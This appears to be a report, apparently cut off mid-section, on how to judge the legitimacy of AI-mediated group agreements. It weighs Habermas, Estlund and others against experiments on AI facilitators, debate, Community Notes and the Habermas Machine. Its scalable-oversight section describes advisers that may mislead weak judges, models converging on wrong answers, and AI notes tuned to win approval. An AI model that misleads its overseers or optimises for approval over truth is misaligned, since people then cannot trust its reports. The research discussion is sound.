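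Habermas also explains why nobody can carry out the test alone. Immanuel Kant thought that a person could judge a norm by imagining themselves in everyone else's place. Habermas replies that this worked only as long as people could take a broadly shared way of life for granted. In a diverse society, he argues, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world, and nobody else can accept or reject it for them. Using a language model to infer five people's reactions from five paragraphs is a version of Kant's method. The model may do this better than a person would, but if Habermas is right, predicting that people would agree cannot replace their actual agreement.

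Habermas thinks that agreement reached through careful discussion helps to make a norm valid, whereas it is only a sign that a factual claim is true. People who agree after such discussion that early voters keep voting, for example, may still be wrong. Endorsement therefore matters much more on this view than under the correctness standard, but only when the discussion meets demanding conditions.

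The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of these conditions, which Habermas borrowed from Robert Alexy. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No one may use coercion to stop others from doing so. An evaluator can check most of these conditions. In the voting-age session, excluding 16- and 17-year-olds breaks the rule about taking part. The session only partly satisfies the rule about questioning claims, because a member can criticise the draft but can't press the person who believes in the turnout effect for an answer.

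Few real discussions meet all the conditions, and people may keep disagreeing however long they talk. Habermas did not think that laws must wait for unanimity. In his political theory, as Revel and Pénigaud describe it, informal public discussion raises problems and reasons, and then parliaments, courts and governments make binding decisions and justify them to the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought democratic procedures legitimate partly because citizens expect them to produce results of reasonable quality, so he does not judge a decision by its procedure alone.

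### Christiano and Peter on equality

*Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020) divides democratic theorists into two main camps. Instrumentalists value democracy for its results, and proceduralists think the process is valuable in itself. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes its result legitimate, whatever the result is. Their main argument is that people will always disagree about which results are good. Without a shared standard for judging results, people can justify a decision to those who oppose it only by the fairness of the process.

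Thomas Christiano explains this fairness in terms of equality, arguing that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals. The word "publicly" is important for AI mediation. With a show of hands, everyone can see that each hand counts once. If a mediator gives exactly equal weight to each of the five members, but does so in calculations that none of them can follow, they can't see that it has treated them equally.

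Fabienne Peter adds a requirement about knowledge. In her view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a democratic discussion that is both politically fair and epistemically fair, meaning fair in how it treats what people claim to know. The discussion should include people with different knowledge, expose claims to criticism, and give nobody's word more weight than it deserves. In the case of the mistaken finding about Austrian turnout, someone who judges by correctness objects that the group's reason was false. On Peter's account, the objection would be that the members had no proper chance to test the finding, for instance because the mediator presented it as settled. If they did test it and still missed the coding error, their procedure could be sound and their statement legitimate despite the false premise.

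Judging the agreement by its procedure seems right for deciding responsibility, since nobody can blame five volunteers for missing an error that professional researchers also missed for years. Procedure is less satisfactory as the only standard for judging the statement itself, because once somebody finds the error, the group has a good reason to reconsider, however well it behaved the first time.

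### Estlund on authority and the coin toss

David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he denies that knowing more gives someone a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

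Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund proposes another test, that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A person who believes that his race should rule others will reject political equality, but his view doesn't qualify, so his objection carries no weight. A mistaken view can still qualify, however. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, Estlund argues, a state could not use it to justify coercing atheists. By the same reasoning, excellent moral judgement doesn't entitle an AI system to decide for reasonable people who doubt its expertise.

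Estlund also rejects the view that fairness alone is enough. Tossing a coin to choose between a voting age of 16 and 18 would be perfectly fair, because nobody would have more influence than anyone else, and it would be much cheaper than an election. Yet almost nobody would accept it. Estlund infers that people value democracy partly because they expect it to decide more intelligently than a coin.

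Proceduralists can explain why a vote is better than a coin flip. Christiano can say that a coin doesn't treat people as equals in the relevant sense, since it ignores everyone's views. Philip Pettit, who defends democracy as a system of equal control by citizens, can say that a coin gives them no control at all. One might also say that a vote, unlike a coin, tends to select what most people think best. These answers explain what is wrong with the coin without assuming that majorities are wise. They are less effective against the objection that a procedure could consult everybody equally and still reliably make terrible decisions.

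Estlund's own position, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two concerns. A legitimate procedure must do better than chance at finding good decisions, and it must be the best, or nearly the best, at this among the procedures that can be defended in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. He compares such a procedure to a jury trial. Private citizens shouldn't punish someone a jury has wrongly acquitted, and a jailer shouldn't release someone a jury has wrongly convicted. The verdict binds them, within limits, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. If juries decided at random, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect a mistaken verdict. By the same reasoning, people may have a duty to obey a mistaken law, unless it is too unjust.

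To explain this duty without actual consent, Estlund argues that people who wrongly refuse consent are still under authority. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, a dissertation, disputes this step. It also argues that real democracies choose correct policies no more often than chance would. If so, they would fail Estlund's test. He relies on public discussion rather than Condorcet's jury theorem to explain how democracies could do better than chance, because he thinks voters may share systematic errors.

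An AI mediator would have to meet both parts of the standard. Its developer might show in private tests that groups reach better-informed decisions with it than without it. That would be evidence of quality, but the people affected could not examine that evidence, so they might reasonably refuse to rely on it. A published test that critics could repeat would come closer to what Estlund requires.

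Estlund's theory also makes a group statement harder to defend than a vote. Majorities can back claims that contradict each other, as when the five accept both premises for votes at 16 but reject the conclusion. He thinks this is no problem for democracy, because a committee that votes makes a decision and need not hold a collective opinion. But a mediator usually writes "we believe" and gives reasons. Once a text presents the group's reasoning, the members can't excuse a contradiction by saying they only took a vote.

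Cristina Lafont thinks that even a modest appeal to good results gives citizens the wrong role. According to the encyclopedia, she objects that epistemic arguments for democracy treat citizens as suppliers of information who should defer once the correct answer is known. She thinks others owe each citizen a justification. A council would treat residents as mere suppliers if it fed a thousand of their comments into an AI mediator and announced the best policy. It could meet part of her objection by explaining to the residents who lost why it had not followed their comments. Peter thinks the general worry about deference is overstated and argues that legitimate government may sometimes require deference.

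### Filling the gap left by moral uncertainty

Steingrüber and Baum examine an argument that connects these theories to AI. They ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the values built into AI systems, but much of their reasoning also applies to agreements that a group reaches with AI's help.

1. Reasonable people disagree about what is right. They also disagree about whether such questions have answers, whether there is only one answer to each, and how anyone could know it.
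2. The rational response to this disagreement is to be uncertain.
3. Someone who was certain that a rule was correct could justify imposing it by showing that it was correct. Uncertainty takes this justification away and leaves a gap.
4. The people who set an AI system's rules may impose their values on its users. If a personal assistant refuses to buy meat, for example, its designers have restricted what the user can do.
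5. If everyone affected has a say in the rules, this political justification can fill the gap.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that the case for the democratic approach depends on four further claims: that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that leaving the rules to experts could not prevent it. They find difficulties with all four.

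An AI system's rules are coercive only if people have little choice but to use that system. A user whose assistant won't buy meat can use another assistant or go to the shop, just as a customer of a vegan supermarket can go elsewhere. A mediator for public decisions is different, because a country has one voting age and people can't get a different one by switching software. The mediator's rules can therefore easily be coercive if its output determines the law, but not if the output is only a suggestion.

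If people are so uncertain about morality, it is unclear how they can know that coercion would be unjustified, or that it needs a justification at all. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people can be fairly sure of some moral claims and unsure of others. That seems enough to resolve the problem, because few people who disagree about eating meat also disagree about whether forcing others is normally wrong.

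A harder problem is that there may be other ways to justify a rule under uncertainty. One is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be true and choosing the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose designers think it 70 per cent likely that eating meat is permissible and 30 per cent likely that it is seriously wrong. On the permissive view, an assistant that buys meat on request scores 10 and one that refuses scores 0. On the strict view, buying scores 0 and refusing scores 30. The expected score is then 7 for buying (0.7 × 10) and 9 for refusing (0.3 × 30). By this method, the designers should make the assistant refuse, even though they think eating meat is probably permissible.

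Experts could use this rule without asking the public, but someone has to choose the numbers, and people who disagree about meat will disagree about those too. If the strict view gave refusal a score of 20 instead of 30, for example, refusal's expected score would be 6, and the assistant should buy the meat. So even though the method gives experts a reason for their choice, the people who must live with that choice may still have no reason to accept it.

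Steingrüber and Baum raise two objections to the claim that a democratic process could supply the justification. Any such process needs rules, such as that votes are equal or that nobody may be excluded, and these are moral assumptions too. A group can't justify them by a vote without first assuming that the vote is fair. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide a decision, so someone has to add to it. In AI mediation, the text everyone accepts may be as vague as the draft about listening to young people, which left the voting age undecided. If an official or a model fills in the rest, the problem of imposing values returns.

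The difficulty about rules affects every procedure, including rule by experts, so it doesn't count against democratic ones in particular. The difficulty about minimal agreement is more serious for mediators, because people use them to find common ground. A parliament can avoid it by majority vote, but then the losers need a reason to accept the result, which brings back the arguments from equality.

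On the last claim, Steingrüber and Baum observe that experts could prevent coercion by keeping AI systems with different values available. This suits assistants but not decisions that must be the same for everyone. They conclude that experts and democratic processes may each be insufficient alone, and they favour combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies. In one version they describe, the public says which considerations are relevant and experts add any that are missing. For the voting age, residents might raise maturity, tax and fairness to the young, and an expert might add the correction to the Austrian study.

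### Why a mediator should not replace a vote

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews one selected citizen and works out who should govern the United States. Revel and Pénigaud ask why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting in a similar way, since voting is a crude record of what people want.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no "collective will" for an AI mediator to discover, because the answer depends on the procedure. In one of their examples, seven people choose among voting ages. Four rank them 16, 17, 18; two rank them 17, 18, 16; and one ranks them 18, 17, 16. If each person names a favourite, 16 wins with four votes. If each gives two points to their favourite and one to their next choice, 17 wins by 9 points to 8. Both methods are defensible. A mediator that announces what the group wants has used some such method, whether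 or not anyone notices. Revel and Pénigaud therefore recommend treating its output as a compass that suggests directions, not as a fixed marker that determines the route.

They give several reasons for not letting the output bind people. Legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules for transferring power must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that others can see them too. People understand how one person, one vote works, but not how a language model turns their paragraphs into a conclusion, so they can't give informed consent to that process.

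Citizens should also have equal control over the decision. A developer may promise that the model gives every contribution the same attention, but contributors can't verify this. If they think the result is wrong, they need someone who can answer for it. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any conclusion, but it has no moral responsibility for the decision and gives no stable account of its own reasons. Revel and Pénigaud admit that politicians make up reasons too, but voters can hold politicians accountable.

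Their last reason concerns deference. People give officials authority on conditions and can withdraw it. If everyone regarded an AI system as far wiser than any human, nobody would feel qualified to contest its judgement, and its authority would become unconditional.

The argument about transparency is weaker than it may seem. Few voters could carry out the count in an election that transfers votes between candidates, yet most people don't think such elections illegitimate. They can rely on published rules, observers and recounts. A mediator with a published voting rule and a record of its drafts could offer similar safeguards, and better tools for inspecting models might help further. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer, because people could not vote a model out of office even if they understood it perfectly.

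Revel and Pénigaud are hopeful about non-binding uses of AI. They propose "AI Reflectors", which would question people about their views and then summarise where the group agrees and where it can't. They concede that these would be harder to interpret than the Habermas Machine, because they might not include a table of how much each person supports each statement. This is a reasonable trade for a tool that helps people understand one another, but a bad one for a tool used to make law.

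### Objections to relying on procedure

A fair procedure can produce an unjust result. Suppose the village changes its rules so that forty pickers vote alongside the fifty households. Everyone speaks and every vote counts equally, but the households win by 50 to 40 and the pickers still lose their passports. A pure proceduralist could reply that the decision damages the procedure itself, because people who can't leave can't take part as equals next time. That is true, but taking the passports is wrong mainly for other reasons. Rawls and Estlund have a better answer, because both limit what a majority can make binding. But an evaluator must then judge some results directly, as well as the process.

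Consultation can also be staged. Revel and Pénigaud warn that politicians may use AI summaries to justify decisions they have already made. Even in a citizens' assembly, the sponsors often choose the experts, set the pace and frame the question. A council that has already decided to close a library might ask residents what to do with the building. A mediator could find real agreement on a café and a crèche, and the council could report that it had listened. Revel and Pénigaud think that open-ended questions make this kind of staging harder, because residents can write that they want to keep the library. They add that an AI process may have fewer gatekeepers than an assembly. This is doubtful, since whoever trains and instructs the model is also a gatekeeper.

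A defender of procedure can answer that a staged consultation is a bad procedure, so it already fails the standard. But an evaluator who sees only the session may not notice, because the session itself can be fair. The evaluator also has to check what happened before and after, including whether the council had signed the contract to sell the building before it invited comments, and whether any result would have changed its mind.

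Another difficulty is that an agreement can affect people who had no part in making it. In the voting-age session, these people include the 16- and 17-year-olds, and on immigration the problem is larger. Arash Abizadeh argues that because borders coerce people who want to enter, democratic principles require giving foreigners as well as citizens a say in border policy. David Miller disputes this. The two sides can't settle the matter by a fair vote because they disagree about who should be allowed to vote.

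It may be impossible to include everyone a decision affects, and future generations can't take part. A group can still reduce the problem by inviting some of the people affected, asking others to speak for those who can't come, and claiming less for the result. For example, it can accurately report that five adults agreed instead of claiming that "the public agrees". A mediator can help by listing which affected groups contributed nothing, but it should not invent their opinions and count them as participation.

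Finally, insisting on a good procedure can protect the status quo. Suppose tenants and a landlord agree to mediate a dispute about a leaking roof, and no repairs will happen until everyone approves a text. The landlord can wait, but the tenants live with the leak while the polite discussion continues, and their only alternative, a protest, looks like a breach of good faith. The same happens on a larger scale if the voting age stays at 18 until nearly everyone agrees to change it.

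Estlund considers a more extreme case, in which one side threatens violence and the other can either apply pressure of its own or keep reasoning while the first side overpowers it. He argues that the weaker side need not follow the rules of ideal discussion when the other side breaks them. The right response is the one more likely to produce the result that a discussion without threats would have reached. This explains why a strike or a protest can be part of a legitimate process, but the argument is easy to abuse because almost everyone in a conflict believes that the other side started it. For less extreme cases, deadlines and a majority vote at the end are safer remedies because they discourage delay.

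### What to require of an AI mediator

These theories differ on why procedure matters, but in practice they lead to similar questions. The table restates those questions as checks an outsider could carry out.

| Subject | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Who wrote it, and whether participants could change it | The sponsor had already settled the main issue |
| The participants | Who chose them, by what rule, and which affected groups are missing | The report speaks for "the public" without saying who took part |
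| The system | Who chose, built and paid for it, and who can change its instructions | The sponsor can alter the instructions without telling anyone |
| Its working | Whether outsiders can see the instructions, the voting rule and the rejected drafts, and trace each claim to a contribution | Only the final text is public |
| Objections | Whether participants can correct, reject or add a dissent to the text, and who must reply | Participants can only give a rating |
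| The decision | Which person or body decides, whether it must give reasons, and how people can remove it | The text takes effect automatically |

Evaluators can run some of these checks without access to the model's inner workings. To test whether a mediator treats contributions equally, they can run it again with the same five paragraphs in a different order. If the member whose paragraph comes first always gets the most space, the treatment is not equal. They can also remove one opponent's paragraph and see whether the statement changes. If it never does, that opponent's participation was only nominal. A model's output varies somewhat from run to run, so evaluators must repeat each test many times. Asking participants whether the process felt fair cannot replace these tests, because participants see only one run.

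An agreement's effects should determine how strict the requirements are. A book club that uses a mediator to choose its next novel can ignore most of the requirements in the table, because any member who dislikes the result can stay at home. A council that uses one to decide where to put a waste incinerator should meet them all, since the neighbours can't easily leave.

The check on who decides needs particular care, because a human signature may mean very little. Councillors who receive a polished text with 90 per cent reported support may approve it without reading the comments behind it. An evaluator can look at how often they have amended or rejected such texts, and whether they can explain a decision without quoting the text. If they have approved fifty texts in a row without a change, the mediator may be making the decisions, even if the council's rules give that power to councillors.

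## Experiments on questions whose answers can be checked

A council could run a fair consultation and still rely on the mistaken Austrian finding about early voters. To learn which methods protect groups from such errors, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They vary the kind of AI help and count how often people or AI judges answer correctly.

### Moderated discussion

In a hidden profile task, each member of a group has only some of the facts, and the group can be sure of the right answer only by combining them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three strangers, who used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings for every candidate, four that everyone had and two that nobody else had. The right candidate was the one with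 the most "exceptional" ratings, but the ratings each person saw pointed to a different candidate.

In two thirds of the groups, the language model GPT-5 read the chat and sent a message when it judged that one would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had gone quiet, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too soon. It had no access to the ratings that would have revealed the right answer. Unaided groups chose the right candidate 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for groups with the AI facilitator, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

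A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter rather than from better use of the facts. The private version of the facilitator also suggests this. Groups with the private version mentioned an average of 1.9 private facts about the right candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 in unaided groups, yet they did as well as groups with a public facilitator, which mentioned 2.3.

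An earlier and larger experiment found no gain in accuracy. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. But they chose the best city only 23 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for unaided groups and 30 per cent for groups with a human facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance. In this task every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, so the groups began by agreeing, whereas Córdova's groups began by disagreeing. Alsobay's facilitator was also not instructed to argue against an early favourite. Either difference could explain why only one of the facilitators helped.

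Unanimity was a poor guide to accuracy in the city task. In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members reported the same decision, but only about a quarter of the groups had chosen the best city. Questionnaires were no better as a guide, since Córdova's participants rated their discussions about equally well with and without the facilitator, even though groups in one condition were right far more often. On a political question, an evaluator may have only votes and questionnaires.

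### Debate, single advisers and cooperation

Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison with human judges, used scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge decided which of two statements was true, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

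The comparison favours debate in two ways. Its judges started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and the single adviser had to defend the false statement half the time. Even after a debate, judges did only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several judges' answers helped more. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

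AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also formed panels from copies of one model, some of which they had instructed to start from a false belief. When a panel of three had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority, and minority judges who were right were no less likely to change than those who were wrong. A mediator instructed to keep going until everyone agrees could also make a group less accurate.

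In one study, AI judges were more accurate when their advisers cooperated than when they debated. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the cooperative method, the two strong models act as advisers and look for the crux of their disagreement, and either may change its answer. A much weaker model then gives the final answer. It was right 62.1 per cent of the time after cooperation, 49.2 per cent after a debate in which neither adviser could concede, 57.0 per cent with advice from two models that never saw each other's arguments, and 19.6 per cent without help.

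In the cooperative version, however, the advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. A judge who always followed the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with cooperation. Nearly all the errors were what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, where both advisers settle on the wrong answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, these traps were so common on the hardest set of questions that cooperation scored about 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for independent advice. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. A group that used it would do well to record both original answers, so that people could see which adviser changed its answer and why.

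In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and then argued for its own solution. This is closer to ordinary AI advice than making a model defend an answer it would not have chosen. In the debate version, a second model decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct, which the researchers could check by running the code or comparing the puzzle solution with the known answer.

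Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than the single adviser in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, it could also be that the more capable models simply did better. A single critique with no rebuttals gave almost all the benefit. This suggests that mediators could take the simple precaution of having a second model write one critique of the factual claims in a draft, provided that someone then checks the critique.

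### Contested public claims

Some factual questions are so political that people already have firm opinions about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a session with a single AI adviser.

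The judges with mainstream views were not much better than the sceptics at first, because people with a sound general view can still misjudge particular claims. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. A single adviser harmed only the mainstream judges, who finished at 56 per cent with an adviser and 71 per cent with a debate. Sceptics finished at 64 per cent with an adviser and 69 per cent with a debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

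Here too the adviser argued for a side chosen at random, which affects how it compares with debate. Judges were right in about 84 per cent of the sessions where the adviser defended the truth and about 37 per cent of those where it defended a falsehood. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be right in about 79 per cent of sessions (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37), more than with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the adviser were right about 70 per cent of the time. Debate is therefore most valuable when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when there is reason to think it may mislead.

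The older experiments suggest that debate works largely by supplying evidence that the judge lacks, such as the correction to the Austrian study. Irving and colleagues illustrated their 2018 proposal with image classification, using debaters who revealed information about a picture to a judge with limited abilities. In 2022, as Carro and colleagues recount, short debates failed to help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could use a text hidden from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

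### Agreement across opposed groups

Social media platforms have no answer key for their users' claims, so some use agreement between opponents as a substitute, an approach known as bridging. On X, users write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the core of the system. Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as

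$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall average, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generously the user rates notes, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's. The model infers both viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If a note's viewpoint is 0.8, the last term adds 0.4 to the predicted rating from a user at 0.5 and subtracts 0.4 for a user at −0.5. The model therefore attributes enthusiasm from one side mostly to shared viewpoint. When both sides like a note, shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the model raises *i<sub>n</sub>*. To be published, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet other conditions.

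The formula also holds back notes with few ratings, as if each had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Suppose a note's ratings are on average 0.5 higher than the formula would predict without counting the note's own helpfulness. The note then needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold, or 18 if the average is 0.6. Partly for this reason, X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The rule does meet one demand of procedural legitimacy, because X releases the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 per cent of the system's decisions.

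Audits of accuracy are encouraging but uneven. Laprevotte cites one in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an AI system to check health notes that people had rated helpful. Its judgements differed from theirs about relevance in 11.7 per cent of cases and about correctness in 14.0 per cent. Some notes cited sources that had little to do with their claims. Two human experts examined 89 notes that the system had marked as relevant but wrong to trace the errors. Some of the disagreements may be the system's mistakes. Both audits concern health, so they are weak evidence about notes on immigration or elections.

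Agreement between opponents is good evidence of truth when the two sides tend to make opposite mistakes. Suppose two camps independently judge 100 notes, half of them true, and a system publishes the notes that both approve. Each camp approves 80 per cent of the true notes. Each false note favours one camp, which approves it half the time, while the other approves it one time in ten. The system will then publish 32 true notes (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and two or three false ones (50 × 0.5 × 0.1), so about 93 per cent of the published notes are true. But if the false notes repeat a mistake that both camps share, each camp may approve 80 per cent of those as well. The system then publishes 32 true notes and 32 false ones, so only half of the published notes are true, the same share as in the original 100.

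The Austrian finding was closer to the shared mistake, because readers on neither side could see the coding error. A well-written note that cited the study could have won support from both sides. Bridging also does nothing about errors that don't divide people along the dimension the model has learned, such as a medical misconception that is equally common on the left and the right. People can manipulate it too. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing, and research showing that accounts can feign agreement with the other side.

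A simpler form of bridging scores a comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. A comment approved by 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another scores 30, so it ranks below one approved by 55 and 50 per cent, which scores 50. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, warn that such rules may favour moderate comments and leave people with stronger views unrepresented. This matters a great deal if a council uses bridging to decide what "the public" thinks about immigration, but less for a fact-check, which isn't meant to represent people's views.

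AI can also write notes designed to pass the bridging test. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never display one. In the system it describes, GPT-4o-mini combines existing notes on a post into 100 candidate texts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random sample of users would rate each candidate, and the Community Notes formula combines the predictions. The system also rejects candidates that use biased language, speculate, add new links or exceed 280 characters. For 100 posts, participants compared the winning text with the best existing note and preferred the Supernote 75.2 per cent of the time. They also rated Supernotes more helpful than a plain AI summary in 61.5 per cent of comparisons.

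None of these steps checks whether the claims are true. Participants rated quality, clarity, coverage, context and argumentativeness, so the experiment measured how much they endorsed a factual text. If the notes that go into a Supernote share a false claim, the system may produce a clearer and more persuasive version of it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) likewise measures AI-written notes by the helpfulness score. X has allowed AI systems to submit notes since July 2025, but human users still rate them. As AI writers get better at predicting what both sides will accept, that acceptance may become weaker evidence that a note is true.

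### Fidelity to what people said

Fidelity is how accurately a summary or statement reports what participants said, and an evaluator can check it even when the group's conclusion has no ground truth. For the draft on the voting age, the evaluator can read the five paragraphs to see who mentioned more teaching about politics and whether they meant it as a condition or only as a good idea. If one person called it desirable and the draft presents it as a condition for everyone, the draft is inaccurate, whatever the right voting age is.

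*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing AI summaries of public opinion on a large scale. For the dataset, 300 Americans answered each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, giving 3,000 written opinions. Five language models produced 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it would be for making policy.

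The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict human scores. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked everything in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. DeliberationJudge is clearly better, but it still gets many individual cases wrong, so it is more useful for comparing averages over thousands of opinions than for checking whether a summary has misrepresented one participant.

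To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. DeliberationJudge gave summaries lower representativeness scores for those who said yes than for everyone else, whichever model wrote the summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The tariff gap is similar to the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models compared.

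People who think they hold a minority view may be mistaken, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, although the people who held them hardly overlapped with those who thought they were in the minority. Dividing the opinions at random produced almost no gap, so group size can't explain the result.

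It is less certain that the summaries are at fault. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and an automatic judge may have trouble recognising a hesitant opinion even in a summary that includes it. The training data are also limited, because the 4,500 raters had not contributed to the summaries they scored, so their ratings measure how well a summary fitted a stranger's view. Some gap is to be expected in any short text, because a view held by three people in a thousand will get less space than one held by six hundred. How much space a minority view deserves is a separate question with its own mathematical tests.

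Representativeness is also only half of fidelity. A summary could include every participant's view and add a demand that nobody made, and its score for how well it captured each opinion might not fall. To catch this, an evaluator has to check whether participants' contributions support each sentence of the summary. Tessler and colleagues propose going further by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to keep checking that a mediator follows the principles of fairness built into it.

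### What carries over to value questions

For the statement on the voting age, debate could settle whether the Austrian effect is real, a facilitator could establish whether the group overlooked something one of its members knew, and a fidelity check could show whether the draft reports the five opinions correctly. These methods could also correct a mistaken factual belief behind someone's position, such as one about how many 16-year-olds pay tax. None of them could settle how much a gain in turnout should count against doubts about maturity.

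The experiments deliberately leave out the question of how much each consideration should count. In the hiring task, Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so every rating counted equally. A real appointments committee would have to decide whether good teaching matters more than a long list of publications. The city task added one point for each favourable fact and subtracted one for each unfavourable fact. A group that cared more about welcoming residents than about humidity could know all 30 facts, choose a different city for good reasons and still be marked wrong. These tasks measure how well a group applies weights the researchers chose, whereas disagreement about the voting age is largely about what the weights should be.

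Córdova and colleagues say they do not know whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer. Elasky and colleagues are similarly cautious about applying their results where no program can check the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and found that the AI judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced its verdicts. Such an experiment can measure which side was more persuasive, but not how accurate the judge was.

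A high factual score still matters, because a mediator that gets turnout figures wrong will mislead a group about what its values imply. But the score can't measure bias in how the mediator weighs one consideration against another. A mediator that got 95 per cent of the facts about young voters right would get the same score whether it put the supporters' reasons first in every draft or the opponents'.

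## The Habermas Machine experiments and participant endorsement

Researchers without an answer key can still ask participants what they think of the result. The best-known experiments of this kind tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that turns private opinions into a group statement. Tessler and colleagues published them in Science in October 2024, using data collected in 2023 from 5,734 people in the UK. The system was built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results come from a model much weaker at writing than today's.

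### From five opinions to one statement

Each question took a group, usually of five, about 15 minutes. Members first had five minutes to write an opinion in private, knowing that an algorithm would write the group's statement. Most gave a position and a reason, in 65 words on average.

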